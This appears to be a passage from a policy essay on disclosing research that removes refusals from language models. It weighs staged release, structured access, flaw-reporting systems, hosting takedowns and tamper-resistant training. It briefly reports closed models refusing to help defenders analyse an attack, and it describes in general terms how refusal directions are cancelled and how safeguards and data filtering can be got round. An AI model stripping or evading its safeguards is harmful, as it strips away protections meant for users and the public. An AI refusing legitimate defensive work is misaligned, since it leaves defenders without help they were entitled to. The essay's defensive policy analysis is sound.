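Researchers could publish a description of a transfer method first, then code, then finished directions. But they would learn very little about misuse between releases, because people run altered models on their own machines. Other scientists might find errors during that time, which is useful but doesn't require a staged release.

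Researchers could also demonstrate a method only on old or weak models, much as OpenAI released the smaller GPT-2 models first. Shevlane calls model size a very imprecise control, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at causing harm. For a transfer method, this precaution would avoid giving readers a ready-made direction for the newest model, but they could still apply the method to that model themselves.

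### Structured access

Shevlane proposes structured access, which lets people use an AI system without getting the information they would need to copy or alter it. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Approved customers sent text to the model over the internet, and OpenAI could set rules, monitor use and close accounts. The weights stayed on OpenAI's servers, so customers couldn't remove the restrictions.

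The idea also works for research. A scientist could send a company a program that analyses a model's activations, and the company could run it and return the results. Or the company could give approved researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Either would be safer than the outside approach Cristofano suggested for studying how closed models refuse, because the company would see the findings at once and could act on them before publication.

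Structured access does much less for open-weight models. Shevlane calls controlling software on a user's own computer "an uphill struggle". A research team could keep a transfer method on its own server and offer only its protective uses. For example, a customer could send activations to MATCHA's detector of false answers and get back a score without receiving the map between models. But a reader of the paper could learn a similar map from ordinary prompts, so the team would also have to keep the method secret. Other scientists then couldn't check it, and the gain in safety would be tiny.

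The proposal suits security testers better, because they want a model that doesn't refuse but don't necessarily need its weights. A service could check their identities and log their prompts, which goes further than Abliteration.ai's present controls.

Shevlane acknowledges the objection that structured access gives AI companies more power, and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argues that open release gives everyone the freedom to use a model but no power over how others use it. Wide availability doesn't necessarily help the weak. For example, anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them.

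This reply is good for products but weaker for research. A scientist who wants to examine a model's safeguards isn't asking for power over other users, and the company that decides on the request may not welcome the findings. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that access programmes could entrench existing inequalities between researchers. It recommends standard procedures for granting access and suggests that a US public programme, the National AI Research Resource, could set them. Without such procedures, an independent researcher like Cristofano might struggle to get access that a well-known university laboratory would get easily.

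### Warning developers first

Coordinated disclosure depends on knowing whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems were run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Many AI researchers didn't know that these systems existed, or which one to use. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports.

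The researchers found the worst problems with flaws that affect several companies' models, such as the 2023 jailbreak strings. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw. Someone who reports a flaw to one company therefore can't assume that any other company will hear of it.

One proposal is a form with six required fields. It produces a report in a standard format, which the user can send to many developers, agencies and databases at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar system, in which a coordination centre labels each report and organisations subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for instance, would receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3". The paper also recommends legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

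A shared form would have suited the transfer papers, since Cristofano and the PRISM team each altered models from several companies. But the four developer forms in the survey all belong to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and Longpre and colleagues consulted mostly North American and European organisations. Many of the models in refusal-removal research come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Z.ai, so a reporting network without them would leave out some of the people with the most reason to receive reports.

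Warning the right people about a method is useful only if they can do something about it. Suppose a team finishes a paper on transferring refusal removal between models on 1 June, sends it to the developers of the affected models and posts it 90 days later, on 30 August.

| Kind of model | What the developer could do by 30 August | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with private weights | Check for related attacks and add filters | Little, because outsiders can't apply the method |
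| Open-weight, already released | Warn businesses that use it and offer an improved version | None on copies whose users want the refusals gone |
| Open-weight, not yet released | Test the method, retrain the model, or postpone the release | Possibly a more resistant model |

The result would be very different for the hosted model if the paper helped outsiders write jailbreak prompts. In 2023 the companies had only a few days' notice, but they had blocked the published attacks by August. With 90 days' notice, they could probably have blocked them before publication, though they would still have had no general solution.

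A business that runs an already released model could use the 90 days to add filters around it. The filters would help prevent misuse by its own customers, who can't access the weights. They wouldn't affect private copies, and people would keep downloading the vulnerable version during the 90 days.

Advance notice is most likely to help with a model that the developer hasn't released yet, and developers release models often enough for a new one to come out during the notice period. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. If Z.ai had received a 90-day notice about GLM-5.2 at the end of June, the notice period would have still been running when GLM-5.3 came out. Z.ai could have tested GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, which can't be recalled.

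But a developer doesn't need a private warning to learn that people will try to remove a new model's refusals. It can run the public removal programs on the model before release. A notice about transfer helps only if the model resists those programs but not transfer. No transfer paper has yet shown this, so a 90-day wait would have achieved very little for the papers published so far. A short courtesy notice would have been nearly as useful and required almost nothing of the authors.

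### Model-sharing sites and hosting companies

After publication, the sites that distribute altered models and the companies that run them for customers have the most control over those models. Hugging Face matters most because of its size. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Hugging Face Content Policy* that the site bans malicious code, models and datasets. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas adds that uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse before they share anything that could generate pro-terror material or sexual material involving children.

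A strict reading of that duty could cover most abliterated models, because they answer most harmful requests and removing a safeguard is the opposite of reducing a risk. Hugging Face has not applied the policy so broadly. Stokel-Walker reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many others remained. Someone who uploads an altered model can't predict whether it will stay up, because the company judges some machine-learning content case by case and, as ConductAtlas notes, the policy contains no criteria or procedure for doing so.

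Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as the policy's main principle, covering both what users see and how the site's content represents people. This gives a clear reason to remove a model that makes sexual images of a real person, but it doesn't settle what to do about a general-purpose model that will answer almost anything. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company accepts that openness means less control over risk.

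Existing automatic checks don't help much either. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, a partner company scans models for malicious code. An abliterated model can pass this scan because its file doesn't have to contain anything that attacks the user's computer.

A site could search for altered models by label, but uploaders would soon stop using the labels. It could instead send each model a fixed set of harmful requests. With the 110 requests that Orr used, testing 6,500 models would mean judging 715,000 answers, which is probably feasible for a large company. Interpreting the results would be harder, because a base model that has never had refusal training might also answer most of the requests, and researchers have good reasons to share base models.

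Taking models down also tends to move them to other sites rather than eliminate them. Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors and gave their makers brief notice before taking them down. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Abliterated models would be even easier to replace, since anyone with the original can make another in minutes. A takedown could still reduce casual use, because a beginner may not follow a model to an obscure site. Takedowns without notice would be more effective but less fair to uploaders with a legitimate purpose.

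Identity checks are a possible compromise. A site could give stripped models only to people who prove who they are and explain why they want them. But any recipient can pass the file to everyone else. If a site approved 200 people and each had a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%.

Identity checks work better when a company runs the model itself, because customers never receive the file. The company can also add misuse classifiers that keep working after someone has removed the model's refusals, so even a service that sells uncensored answers could block help with biological weapons. Shevlane compares this kind of control to how laboratories that make DNA to order need to screen each order for dangerous sequences.

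Such controls can also block defenders. When closed models refused to analyse the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face's staff used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026) quotes the company's advice that other defenders have a capable model ready on their own systems before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving those systems.

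A hosting company could reduce the problem by enrolling security teams in advance and loosening its filters for them. Hugging Face would presumably have qualified. The incident is a strong argument for giving defenders access to a permissive model but a weaker one for publishing refusal-removal methods, because GLM-5.2 may not have needed altering. It refused none of the ten browser-attack tasks in CAISI's tests.

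### Models that are harder to alter

A developer could also make disclosure matter less by releasing models that resist alteration. Shevlane describes three early methods, published between 2018 and 2021. In one, the developer trains a smaller model on the original's answers, which hides the original's structure and leaves a model less suited to fine-tuning. Another adds weights that have no effect until someone changes them, which makes performance collapse. In the third, the model works well only with a secret key.

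None of these would clearly prevent refusal removal. A person can cancel a refusal direction while the model runs, without changing the stored weights, so a safeguard that reacts only to changed weights might never trigger. A secret key gives no protection if every user receives it, and if only some users do, the model is no longer really open.

More recent results are mixed. O'Brien and colleagues noted that further training soon undoes existing tamper-resistance techniques. Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed a defence that did better against abliteration, but they tested it themselves, and their tests don't show whether it would withstand fine-tuning or a direction transferred from another model.

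Filtering the training data has stronger evidence behind it, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted retraining for far longer. But filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with models already in circulation. Someone could also get round part of the protection by putting the right documents in the prompt. And filtering works only where developers can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. This may be possible for some parts of biology, but it is much harder in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to repair takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit.

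### Secrecy and rediscovery

Critics of restriction argue that secrecy slows defence. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, wrote when his team released a text-generating model in full in 2019 that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against malicious uses. Research on refusals gives this argument some support, because Abu Shairah and colleagues designed their defence to counter a published attack.

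Defenders don't always need full publication, however. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news for research, at first sent the larger version only to researchers who asked by email. The team also found that openness about a defence can help attackers. When it used its own detector to discard the fake articles that were easiest to spot, the detector had more trouble with the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to give a detector to everyone. Developers of open-weight models have little chance to withhold a defence trained into the weights, because attackers get it as soon as the model is released.

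Rediscovery is the more serious difficulty. Suppose five teams are working towards the same method, and each has a 30% chance of publishing it within a year. If one team keeps quiet, the chance that at least one of the other four publishes is still 76%. If all five hold back, the method stays unpublished, although an attacker might still find it alone. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to think about the whole field, and a single team can reasonably doubt that its silence will achieve anything.

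An agreement to withhold methods would need nearly everyone to join. That is unrealistic for refusal removal in open models, because the people who can do it include hobbyists, companies that sell the result, and Weidmann, who regards refusals as censorship. An agreement is more plausible for methods that would expose the refusals of closed models, where less is public and the companies can still fix the weaknesses researchers find.
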